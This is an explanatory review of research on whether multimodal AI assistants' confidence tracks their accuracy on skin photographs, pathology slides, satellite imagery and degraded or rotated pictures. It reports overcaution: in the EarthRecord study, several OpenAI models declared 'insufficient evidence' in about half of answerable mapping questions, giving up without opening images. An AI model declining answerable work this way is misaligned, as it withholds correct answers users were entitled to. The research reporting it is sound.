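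Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the 16 assistants, close to that of the human experts, but The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 led once the score took confidence into account. Gemini 3 Pro had also been the most accurate model on the Korean ultrasound cases, but its stated confidence there barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying which cases to pass to a radiologist.

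## Does the same hold for pathology slides and photographs of skin?

Far fewer studies have measured an assistant's confidence on skin images than on radiology scans, and there is even less evidence on pathology slides. Most tests on skin or pathology images measured only accuracy.

### Why these images are hard

A pathology slide is a thin section of tissue, stained so that the cells and their nuclei stand out. Scanners record it at high magnification, producing an image far larger than an assistant's input. At a common resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a section 15 millimetres wide is 60,000 pixels across. If software shrank the image to the 896-pixel width that Gemma 3 accepts, each pixel would cover about 17 micrometres, which is wider than most cell nuclei. Cropping keeps the detail, but a square section of that width contains about 4,500 crops of 896 × 896 pixels, and someone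 has to choose the relevant ones.

The whole tissue section would take more than a million tokens at Gemma 3's rate of 256 visual tokens per crop. Assistants built for whole slides compress the image much more. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that they need roughly 10,000 visual tokens and 40 to 80 GB of graphics memory per slide.

A photograph of skin looks much more like an everyday picture than a pathology slide does, but the diagnosis can depend on a slight difference in border, colour or scaling. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin may look brown or purple on dark skin, and household lighting also changes the colours. Still, the quality of the pictures may matter less than which diseases they show. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) cites earlier work comparing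 clinicians' and patients' photographs, which traced most of the extra error in dermatology software to a different mix of diseases, not to image quality.

### Little evidence on pathology slides

Byun and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shen and others as evidence of a mismatch between accuracy and reliability in pathology question answering. The paper in their reference list, *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness* by Shen, Szeto and colleagues, contains no pathology slides. It uses chest X-rays and images of skin lesions and the back of the eye, so it is evidence about skin but not about slides.

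None of the 51 pathology systems covered in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* reports calibrated confidence. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) measured confidence, but in models that classify an image by matching it to captions. Their confidence was low and their expected calibration error (ECE) was high. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so these models may have been underconfident, the reverse of the pattern in radiology. Either way, they do not converse, so their results are a poor guide to assistants.

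Yurdem, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Level Uncertainty Quantification in Vision-Language Models for Histopathology Image Analysis*, came closer to a sampling-based measure. They gave 100 small patches of tissue to VILA-M3-8B, LLaVA-Med and PRISM, a small model built for pathology. Each model answered three prompts about each patch, 30 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature, T, is a setting that divides the model's raw scores z for the next token before they become probabilities:

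p = softmax(z / T)

A higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, so repeated answers differ more. VILA-M3 and LLaVA-Med became much less consistent as the temperature rose, while PRISM hardly changed. But the four measures of consistency compare a model's runs with each other, not with a correct diagnosis, so they do not measure calibration. Sampling-based confidence scores in general also depend partly on the temperature the researchers choose, because at temperature 0 a model repeats itself exactly and would have 100% agreement on any image.

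Even accuracy is hard to interpret on pathology questions. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) shows a pathology-trained assistant answering correctly with a blank image, the wrong image or no image. Training on pathology raised accuracy without proportionally improving how well the models tied their answers to visible tissue. High confidence could therefore look justified on a test whose wording gives away the answers, but be misplaced when a patient's diagnosis depends on the slide.

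### Agents that never declined to diagnose

Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram (2026), in *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, tested whether assistants could find the evidence on a whole slide themselves. They used ChatGPT 5.0 in agent mode and Surfer, an agent from H Company. Both operated a slide viewer in a web browser. The 35 slides, kept for teaching in the researchers' archive, showed tumours or tumour-like growths from animals, mostly dogs. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

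| Information given | ChatGPT 5.0 | Surfer | Pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide only | 5.7% | 2.9% | 85.7% |
| Slide, organ and details of the animal | 28.6% | 8.6% | 88.6% |
| Written description of the tissue, no slide | 68.6% | 68.6% | not tested |

Both agents did far better with a pathologist's written description than with the slide, so they had much of the necessary knowledge but could not find or interpret the evidence in the image. They often never looked at the most relevant part of the slide. When ChatGPT had only the slide, 336 of its 455 descriptions of individual features were wrong.

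Neither agent ever declined to give a diagnosis. They tended to name a tumour that was common for the species and organ but was not the one on the slide. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't establish it, because Aubreville and colleagues measured only accuracy, and their prompt asked for a completed form that included a diagnosis. An assistant with 5% confidence in each answer could have filled in the form the same way.

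### Confidence ratings on patients' photographs

Dolphin and Knowles ran the most direct test on skin. They used SCIN, a public collection of photographs people took of their own skin problems, and selected 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged clear enough to grade. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each gave up to three ranked diagnoses per case and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. All three are low- or mid-priced models, and their makers sell stronger ones.

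For the confidence analysis, a diagnosis counted as right if at least one of the three dermatologists had listed it. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison on 78 harder cases. There, the researchers took one dermatologist at a time and checked that dermatologist and each model against the other two.

| | Diagnoses rated 5 that were right | Correlation between the model's confidence in its first diagnosis and the dermatologists' confidence | First diagnosis listed by at least one of two dermatologists |
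|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67% | 0.08 | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | between 47% and 67% | 0.18 | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 0.05 | 34.2% |
| The remaining dermatologist | – | – | 58.1% |

If a rating of 5 means certainty, the models were 33 to 53 points overconfident at the top of the scale. Some of that gap comes from the method. Reading 4 out of 5 as 80% is a convention, because the ratings are not probabilities. The dermatologists also often disagreed, so even an excellent diagnostician would not always match them. About a tenth of Claude's diagnoses matched none of SCIN's 370 conditions and were counted as wrong. For these reasons, Dolphin and Knowles do not claim that the models are overconfident in an absolute sense.

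The ratings hardly varied, which is more telling. Each model's average rating for its first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. These ratings were almost unrelated to the dermatologists' confidence in the same cases. A clinic that referred patients whenever the model reported low confidence would miss many cases that dermatologists found difficult.

When the researchers pooled first, second and third choices, diagnoses with higher ratings were more often correct. But a model that always rated its first choice 4 and its third choice 2 would show the same trend, even though its ratings would not reflect which patients were difficult.

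Confidence ratings from dermatologists can be much more informative. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, the dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 on lesions where they rated their confidence 1 to 0.90 where they rated it 5. A specialised algorithm scored 0.75 and 0.82 on the same two groups, so cases that are hard for people may be only slightly harder for software. This complicates the test on SCIN, because a model's confidence could be unrelated to what dermatologists find difficult and still track the model's own mistakes. An AUROC for the first diagnoses would test this, but Dolphin and Knowles don't report one.

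### Token probabilities on skin lesions

Shen and colleagues measured token-level confidence. They showed GPT-4o-mini four labelled examples, then asked it to classify a new image as malignant or benign. The images came from HAM10000, a collection of pigmented skin lesions photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of the two labels.

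On 1,062 patients, accuracy was 74.8% and ECE was 23.7 points. These figures don't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Its mean confidence could have been as high as 74.8 + 23.7 = 98.5% or as low as 74.8 − 23.7 = 51.1%, and both are possible when a model chooses between two labels. The same model's ratings on SCIN suggest that overconfidence is more likely, but they are a different measure on a different kind of picture.

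The calibration error also differed by 5.0 points between men and women, and by 30.3 points between patients under 60 and older patients. An error can't be negative, so it must have been at least 30 points in one of the two age groups. An average over all patients can hide a difference of this size.

The paper's proposed remedy, CALIN, first runs the same question through the model without an image. The model then has no basis for favoring either label, so CALIN treats any preference as bias and divides it out of the model's later answers. It repeats the process with the patient's age or sex in the question, then combines the two corrections. ECE on the skin lesions fell to 2.7 points and the difference between age groups to 3.1, while accuracy stayed the same. Used alone, the first correction left an ECE of 22.6 points and the second left 14.1.

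This is a large improvement in ECE, but Shen and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the corrected scores would help a doctor tell which answers are wrong. They also tested only one model.

### A confident misreading

*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) includes an early example of a confident mistake. Gemini misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, with a confidence of 0.8. It described the lesion as "a round, firm, red papule with a central crater" and said this cancer often looks like that. LLaVA gave the same wrong diagnosis with a confidence of 0.75, based on a red spot. GPT-4V classified the lesion correctly and said its confidence was lower because it lacked information.

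A doctor has to touch a papule to tell whether it is firm, and a photograph can't show this. Gemini may have taken the word "firm" from a typical description of the disease. The diagnosis fits the description, as it did when GPT-5 reported cysts in normal kidneys, so a reader can't detect the mistake from the explanation alone.

### Tests that measured only accuracy

Most other tests of general assistants on skin did not record confidence, and the kinds of mistakes they found varied. In *Diagnostic performance of generative pretrained transformer -4 with vision technology*, GPT-4V detected 51% of malignant lesions from dermatoscope images, and dermatologists detected 75%. When it also had ordinary photographs of the lesions, GPT-4V detected 67%, compared with 87% for the dermatologists, but it raised fewer false alarms.

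In *Beyond the Surface*, by contrast, GPT-4 diagnosed melanoma in 71 of 200 images, but only 21 of those were melanomas. Its accuracy was 65.5%, while answering "not melanoma" every time would have scored 80%. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo* also found many false alarms. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on real dermatology consultations, where it recognised about 60% of severe cases and wrongly classed about 35% of the others as severe. The study used a language model to judge severity.

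### Differences by skin tone

Dermatologists often describe skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. The images in *Beyond the Surface* covered types I to IV, and only 12 of the 200 were type IV. SCIN has a wider range, but Dolphin and Knowles do not report confidence by skin tone. In their set of 78 cases, only about 18 people reported type V or VI, too few for a reliable comparison. Shen and colleagues compared patients only by age and sex.

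Dolphin and Knowles report that audits of earlier, specialised dermatology software found differences in performance between skin types. If assistants are also less accurate on some skin types and their confidence does not fall to match, they will be more overconfident on those skin types, but none of these studies tests that.

### Does the radiology pattern carry over?

The same probably holds for photographs of skin, at least in part. The high, nearly constant ratings on SCIN resemble the stated confidence of the open models that misread brain MRI. However, the evidence comes mainly from one study of three cheaper models, scored against dermatologists who often disagreed with each other. For pathology slides, there is too little evidence to tell.

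## How reliable is their confidence on satellite and aerial images?

General-purpose assistants are poor at counting objects and grading damage in satellite and aerial images, but few studies have measured whether their confidence is correspondingly low. The results of those studies are mixed. One open model's token-level confidence was far from its accuracy, while the stated confidence of several leading 2026 assistants separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Small models trained on one kind of satellite image were almost perfectly calibrated on other images of that kind.

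### What changes from above

Objects in an overhead image are often tiny. Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission with public images, records the ground at 10 metres per pixel at best, so a house fills about one pixel and a car less than one. In *EarthJev*, Benfenati, Rinaldi and Tommasino (2026) gave a model Sentinel-2 patches 1.2 kilometres wide. Its encoder turned each patch into 64 visual tokens, so each token covers 150 by 150 metres. Aerial photographs are much sharper, but a whole scene may be too large for the model's input.

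An overhead image also has no natural "up". A street photograph has a right way up, but a ship or an aircraft seen from above can point in any direction. Scale is harder to judge too, since the same grey rectangle could be a shed at one resolution and a warehouse at another.

An ordinary assistant accepts only red, green and blue, so it never receives some of the information in these images. The Sentinel-2 patches have 12 spectral bands, including infrared bands that help distinguish types of vegetation. When Benfenati and colleagues replaced the nine extra bands with their average values, their model's accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Radar images record reflected microwaves and have no natural colours.

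### GPT-4V on overhead images in 2024

*Good at captioning, bad at counting* (Zhang and Wang, January 2024) was an early broad test of GPT-4V and four open models. GPT-4V did best at recognising landmarks, choosing the right name from five options for 67% of 602 American landmarks, while the open models scored between 29% and 40%. It scored 21% on places of worship, no better than guessing. These sites had a median area of only 2,000 square metres, so the images contained few clues about their surroundings.

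The model's counts were much less reliable. The table gives R², which is 1 if the model's counts match the true counts perfectly and close to 0 if they carry almost no information about the true counts.

| What GPT-4V counted | R² |
|---|---|
| Buildings before a disaster | 0.68 |
| Cars | 0.61 |
| Trees | 0.20 |
| Destroyed buildings, from images before and after a disaster | 0.10 |
| Animals | 0.08 |

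These results measure only accuracy, and the landmark prompt would have made doubt hard to observe anyway, because it included instructions to answer "WITHOUT ANY refusal" and to make an educated guess. GPT-4V still refused 5% of the questions, and Qwen-VL-Chat refused 31%. Zhang and Wang counted refusals as wrong, which is reasonable for a test of skill but gives an admission of uncertainty the same score as a wrong answer. Qwen-VL-Chat was right on 43% of the questions it answered, a higher share than any other open model.

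GPT-4V's written reasoning was also unreliable, as it sometimes supported a correct answer with a sophisticated but wrong argument. In one example, it correctly identified Boston City Hall from its Brutalist architecture, but it also argued that the other buildings were too obscure to be likely subjects of an aerial photograph. The second argument would favour a famous building whatever the picture showed.

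### Newer models still struggle with counts and damage

In *EO-Jev*, Abouelhadid, Abuhani and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model from Alibaba, on 30 sets of questions from 23 public collections. They also trained a related model, EO-Jev, on overhead images. The table compares the two models on tasks similar to those of 2024.

| Task | Qwen3.5-9B | EO-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scene (UC Merced) | 75.5% | 93.9% |
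| Type of facility, from 62 classes (fMoW) | 26.0% | 42.9% |
| Counting objects (DOTA-v2) | 35.7% | 47.7% |
| Grading damage to buildings (xBD) | 37.8% | 65.1% |
| Declining to describe an absent object (VHM) | 33.9% | 74.0% |

Guessing would score 25% on damage, so the general model was only 13 points better than chance. Zhang and Wang used the same collection of disaster images, but their R² is for counts of destroyed buildings and can't be compared directly with these percentages.

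Low resolution explains only part of the difficulty with counting. In *EarthJev* (unrelated to Benfenati and colleagues' model of the same name), Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used software to find and enlarge the relevant parts of very large images before Qwen3.5-9B answered. On one test, Qwen3.5-9B then got 72% of colour questions right but only 40% of counting questions.

Other work on disasters is consistent with this, though it concerns models' performance rather than their confidence. *DisasterInsight* (2026), which presents a set of about 134,000 tasks built on the xBD images, reports that models recognised visible damage better than they counted buildings or reasoned about several at once. *HASTE* (2026), which describes a platform for mapping damaged buildings, treats the reliability of such models on fine-grained damage as an open question.

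### Token-level confidence was badly calibrated

Dai and colleagues measured the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B on five collections of questions about very large overhead images. Their measure of confidence was the probability of the option letter for multiple-choice questions and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens for open-ended ones. The mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.194.

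ECE alone does not show that the model was overconfident. This study's formula also converts any confidence below 50% into confidence that the answer is wrong, so a right answer given at 20% confidence counts as a wrong prediction made at 80%. The ECE of 0.194 is therefore not strictly comparable with those from the medical studies.

The researchers then recalibrated the scores by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples:

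P = σ(αz + β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is the raw score, and α and β are fitted. On questions not used in the fit, mean ECE fell to 0.029. They fitted separate curves for different collections, so this does not show that one correction would work on every kind of overhead image. If α is positive, each curve also keeps its answers in the same order of confidence, so the lower ECE does not mean a better AUROC, as with the recalibrated medical scores.

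The same study tested whether confidence could help choose between two answers. The model answered each question twice from the same evidence, once from separate close-ups and once from a single composite picture, and the software kept the answer with the higher confidence. Always using the close-ups gave a mean accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 52.7% when choosing by raw confidence and 53.1% when choosing by recalibrated confidence. Confidence was almost no help, although there may have been little to gain if the two answers usually agreed.

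### Better calibration without better recognition of missing objects

Abouelhadid and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with d3-flash, a version of it trained to give probabilities for a list of options instead of writing an answer. Although that training included no specialised overhead data, d3-flash had a lower ECE than the original on 24 of the 30 sets of questions. Some of its skill at assigning sensible probabilities apparently carries over to unfamiliar images.

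But d3-flash did slightly worse on questions about objects that were not in the image. It correctly said that the answer couldn't be determined in 30% of cases, compared with 34% for the original model. In the published examples, d3-flash sometimes assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to a wrong option, such as the Americas for a site in Oceania. When asked which type of land cover had changed most between two images, it answered "buildings" to 401 of 468 questions, whatever the images showed.

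Rearranging the answer options also changed 41% of the original model's answers on one test, compared with 13.5% of d3-flash's. The probability a model assigns to an option letter partly reflects the letter's position in the list, so a high probability can be misleading even if the model interprets the image the same way each time.

Training on overhead images then raised the share of correct responses about absent objects to 74%. None of the training images came from the collection used for this test, but other collections had supplied similar questions. EO-Jev also had a lower ECE than specialised satellite models on 21 of 28 sets of questions. But the extra training increased ECE on some sets. Abouelhadid and colleagues did not include radar, and they list calibration on new kinds of data as an unsolved problem.

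### Stated confidence about solar panels

In *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model*, Guo and Weng (2025) asked GPT-4o whether small satellite images of rooftops contained solar panels. The model also rated the likelihood that panels were present and its confidence in its answer, each from 0 to 1. The prompt included worked examples with confidences such as 0.90 and 0.87, which may have led the model to copy high values.

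In Guo and Weng's plot, GPT-4o's confidence was usually close to 1 when it correctly found panels and lower, often below 0.5, when it missed them. This is encouraging, but the plot leaves out false alarms, which were the more common mistake in at least one city, Santa Ana, California. A third of the images that GPT-4o labelled as having panels there had none, and the published rates imply about five false alarms for every missed installation. How useful the confidence is in Santa Ana therefore depends mainly on whether it was lower for those false alarms.

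Guo and Weng also estimate that a computer could label 65–70% of images without human review, with over 95% precision, if it accepted only answers with a likelihood of at least 0.90 and a confidence of at least 0.80. These thresholds may bring only a small improvement, because without them GPT-4o was already right on 93% of the Santa Ana images before any extra training and on 94.6% afterwards. They don't report ECE for the stated confidence.

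### Leading assistants with decades of satellite data

The best evidence on current commercial assistants comes from *EarthRecord*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026). They gave twelve models raw satellite data for 56 sites, some of it going back to 1984, and asked 238 questions about changes such as forest loss, shrinking lakes and urban growth. The models worked as agents, able to write and run code and open images in a viewer. Each answered every question three times and stated its confidence each time.

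Twelve of the questions had too little clear data for any conclusion, so each model made 36 attempts where the right answer was "insufficient evidence". The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | "Insufficient evidence" when correct, of 36 | Images viewed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 0.79 | 35 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 0.78 | 36 | 0.26 |
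| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 0.67 | 5 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 78.2% | 0.85 | 36 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.7% | 0.70 | 20 | 0.58 |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Flash were almost equally accurate, but their confidence differed greatly. Gemini stated at least 90% confidence in 89% of its attempts and was right in 85% of those, so about 13% of all its attempts were wrong despite that confidence. Gemini also gave a definite answer to most of the questions that had no definite answer.

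GPT-6 Astra was instead underconfident, with a mean confidence below its accuracy. When questions about what was on the ground required mapping a change from the images, Astra and two related OpenAI models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of attempts, even though the evidence was sufficient. They usually gave up after two or three steps without opening an image. When they did answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. A user would lose many correct answers through this caution, but would be less likely to act on a wrong one.

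These scores are weak evidence of how well the assistants judge what they see, because most agents opened less than one image per attempt on average and calculated many of their answers from the pixel values with code. An agent that computes a lake's area can base its confidence on the quality of the data and on whether the calculation worked, but an assistant answering a question about a satellite picture pasted into a chat does so without either check.

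The agents did worse on questions that required a map made from the images. The six leading models were right in all three attempts on only 61% of these questions, compared with 92% of those they could answer by calculation from variables in the data. The published AUROC combines both kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether confidence was less useful on the harder kind.

Zhang and colleagues also altered one satellite's data in 22 cases, usually by scaling its values by up to 20%, and left the other satellites' data unchanged. An agent could detect the alteration by comparing satellites, but 53.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong and followed the altered values. This part of the study measured accuracy, not confidence, but a correct calculation from altered data would be a poor reason for high confidence.

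### A small model with almost perfect calibration

Benfenati and colleagues built EarthJev, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, from Qwen3.5-0.8B. They widened the model's input to accept all 12 bands of a Sentinel-2 patch and trained it on 70,890 questions about land cover. The questions asked which type of land covers the largest area, whether a type is present, how much of the patch it covers, which quarter holds most of it, and which of two types covers more area.

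EarthJev chooses among lettered options in the prompt without generating text. The software converts the model's raw scores for those letters, at the last position of the input, into probabilities and returns the most probable option.

The training loss was the sum of cross-entropy and the Brier score, both of which reward honest probabilities. Suppose a "yes" is correct with probability q, and the model gives it probability p. The expected Brier loss is

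q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q. Any other value of p gives a higher average loss. Cross-entropy also has its minimum at p = q.

On 36,028 test questions, EarthJev had an accuracy of 86.0% and an ECE of 0.006, with the temperature left at 1. Benfenati and colleagues trained several other models on the same questions for comparison:

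| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| EarthJev, 0.8B | 86.0% | 0.006 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained to write its answer | 86.8% | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 86.6% | 0.005 |
| InternVL3-2B | 87.1% | 0.006 |
| EarthDial-4B, built for satellite images | 89.5% | 0.006 |
| Three classifiers with a fixed list of answers | 85.9–87.5% | 0.047–0.089 |

Models that wrote their answers were equally well calibrated when the researchers used the probability of the written answer, so reading the answer from the option letters was not the reason for the good calibration. The main advantage of EarthJev's method is speed. It took 20 milliseconds per question, while the other language models took 85 to 172. The three classifiers also had a suitable training loss but were less well calibrated, so the loss alone was not enough. Their 20 passes through the training data, compared with one for the language models,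 may have made them overconfident.

Two of these models were also tested on radiology scans. Without training on the test material, Qwen3-VL-2B had an overconfidence gap of 30 points and InternVL3-2B had a gap of 22. The comparison is rough because these figures come from agreement between repeated answers rather than token probabilities, but it suggests that the models' good calibration on satellite images came from the training.

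The test also made good calibration easier. Its images and questions came from the same sources as the training set, and the researchers left out borderline cases, such as patches where two types of land covered nearly equal areas. The model could learn from thousands of labelled examples how often each kind of answer was right. A general assistant has rarely been trained on so many examples from a particular satellite and set of questions.

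Benfenati and colleagues then tested EarthJev on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. Its accuracy was 81.0% on RSVQAxBEN, where the questions are about whether a type of land cover is present, compared with 93.2% on the presence questions in its own test. BigEarthNet.txt includes unfamiliar questions about seasons, counts and which areas touch. EarthJev scored 59.6% on its yes/no questions and 40.1% on its four-option questions, where guessing would score 50% and 25%.

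The results for these two collections include accuracy but not ECE, so we can't tell whether confidence fell along with accuracy. On its own test, EarthJev's mean confidence must have been within one percentage point of 86%. If it had stayed there on BigEarthNet.txt, confidence would have exceeded accuracy by 26 points on yes/no questions and 46 points on the others. The real gap could be much smaller if the model's confidence fell when the questions changed.

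Both collections also use Sentinel-2 patches from the same set as EarthJev's own test, so they test new questions but not new kinds of image. The training patches came from ten European countries in 2017 and 2018, and Benfenati and colleagues state that calibration in other regions and seasons is untested.

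## Do they become less sure when a picture is rotated, taken from an odd angle or degraded?

Assistants become less sure when a picture is noisy or blurred, but their confidence falls much less than their accuracy. Rotation is harder to assess because the main studies of rotated pictures recorded only accuracy. Most of these tests change only the appearance of ordinary photographs, so the subject stays familiar and any loss of accuracy comes from the difficulty of seeing it. A well-calibrated assistant would lower its confidence to match.

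### Noise does lower confidence

In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether confidence responds to picture quality. They showed models pictures of living things and asked about each organism's habits, so a model first had to identify it. They degraded the pictures with several strengths of Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel's value by a random amount. They also supplied a written description of the organism, one sentence at a time, to see how far words could make up for what the noise hid.

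On multiple-choice questions, token-level confidence was lower for noisier pictures and rose as the description got longer. On open-ended questions, semantic entropy was higher for noisier pictures and fell as the description got longer. This measure groups sampled answers by meaning and is higher when they are spread over more groups. Longer descriptions reduced uncertainty fastest for the noisiest pictures, though uncertainty could remain higher than for a clear picture.

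Chen and colleagues plotted uncertainty at each noise level but not accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence fell far enough. A drop in confidence from 90% to 80% would be far too small if accuracy had halved.

### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, measured the confidence that GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus stated when answering questions about degraded images. They degraded the images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make a file smaller. Each type of damage had five levels of severity, so every question came in 16 versions, including the original.

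The researchers used 36 easy questions from a standard collection about everyday photographs and the 42 questions about Japan that Groot and Valdenegro-Toro had used. Thirteen of the Japan questions ask for a count. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

On the easy questions, all three models were overconfident at every severity. Their accuracy fell as the pictures got worse, but their confidence stayed fairly stable. ECE rose most steeply for Claude and Gemini under noise, and only slightly under blur and compression. On the 29 hard questions that did not involve counting, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened under all three types of damage.

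In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added moderate noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. Claude's confidence fell when they blurred a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, but it still mistook a heavily blurred version for Lake Como in Italy with at least 60% confidence.

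For the counting questions, the models had to give a range that they were 95% confident contained the true number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. The models did badly even on the original pictures, so damaging them made no clear difference. The models' best guesses were often close to the true number, but their ranges were much too narrow.

With so few questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 to 18 points. Xuan and colleagues include the study among early analyses that were mostly small or limited to objects. The widening gap is more convincing than any single figure because it appeared in all three models when the same questions were asked with worse pictures. Newer models have since replaced all three.

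### Refusals as a sign of doubt

When the distortion was severe, the models sometimes declined to answer. This was often the right response, because a person could not have answered from some of the pictures either. GPT-4V refused much more often than the other two models on blurred pictures and hard questions, and it had the lowest ECE.

Part of that advantage comes from the scoring. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out when calculating both accuracy and confidence, which removed many of the hardest cases from GPT-4V's score. This scoring favors a model that refuses when it can't make out an image, even though the user gets no answer.

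The models were also more likely to recognise heavy blur than noise, and they sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting, which is made of small coloured dots. The paper contradicts this in its ethics section, which says GPT-4V detects noise but not the other two types of damage. GPT-4V often refused to answer when pictures were blurred, which fits the first account better.

The models rarely refused to count. Out of 208 attempts each, GPT-4V refused nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

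### Two kinds of confidence in poor light

Borszukovszki and colleagues measured only stated confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with token-level confidence in two open models of about 2 billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The test used 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish. Software imitated six faults of phone pictures (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and low resolution), each at three strengths.

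Most of the faults had little effect on accuracy, which limits what the test can show, since a model that can still recognize the dish should stay confident. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) similarly found that mild blur lowered the accuracy of two compressed models by only three points on 100 pictures. The exception in Ferdous's test was severe low light, which cut Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

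The table shows Qwen2-VL-2B's results. Token-level confidence here is the mean probability of the words in the answer.

| Picture | Accuracy | Wrong answers, of about 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token-level confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Tilted by 20° | 99% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
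| Moderate low light | 92% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. In severe low light it was still 87%, which made the model 65 points overconfident. Token-level confidence was hardly better there, falling only about 6 points while accuracy fell by 77.

Under milder damage, token-level confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous emphasises AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, but some of these are based on very few wrong answers. On the original pictures the model made one mistake, so the AUROC of 0.92 means only that about nine in ten right answers had higher confidence than the wrong one. The results for motion blur, low resolution and moderate low light are stronger evidence, because each includes seven or eight mistakes and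 the confidence intervals for the two measures do not overlap.

The advantage disappeared in severe low light, where mistakes were most common. SmolVLM failed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and the AUROC of its token-level confidence was 0.54, close to chance. When asked to state its confidence, SmolVLM gave a readable number in only one of five trial attempts. Ferdous recommends checking a picture's quality before it reaches the model, because a confidence threshold would miss these errors.

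The examples in the prompt may have made Qwen2-VL-2B more likely to repeat the same percentage. Both models are very small, and the study doesn't show whether larger ones behave the same way.

### Which way up is the picture?

The tilts in Ferdous's test were at most 20 degrees. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested larger rotations by asking models whether a photograph had been turned 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. RotBench has 350 photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, split into a set of 300 and a set of 50. The researchers removed pictures that look much the same at every angle, such as a plain tabletop seen from above.

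The table shows accuracy on the smaller set, where guessing would give 25%. These are measurements of accuracy only.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
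| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The models identified upright photographs almost perfectly, and most of the commercial ones did well on upside-down photographs. None could reliably tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. High accuracy on upright pictures alone does not show that a model can recognise orientation, because "0 degrees" may be its default answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, was right on 95% of upright pictures but only 3% of upside-down ones.

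GPT-5's average accuracy on the two sideways orientations was 50%, which is what a model would score if it always recognised that a picture was sideways but guessed which way it had been turned. A calibrated model in that position would divide its confidence about equally between the two directions. RotBench recorded only the option each model chose, so its scores can't distinguish a model that did this from one that was certain of the wrong direction.

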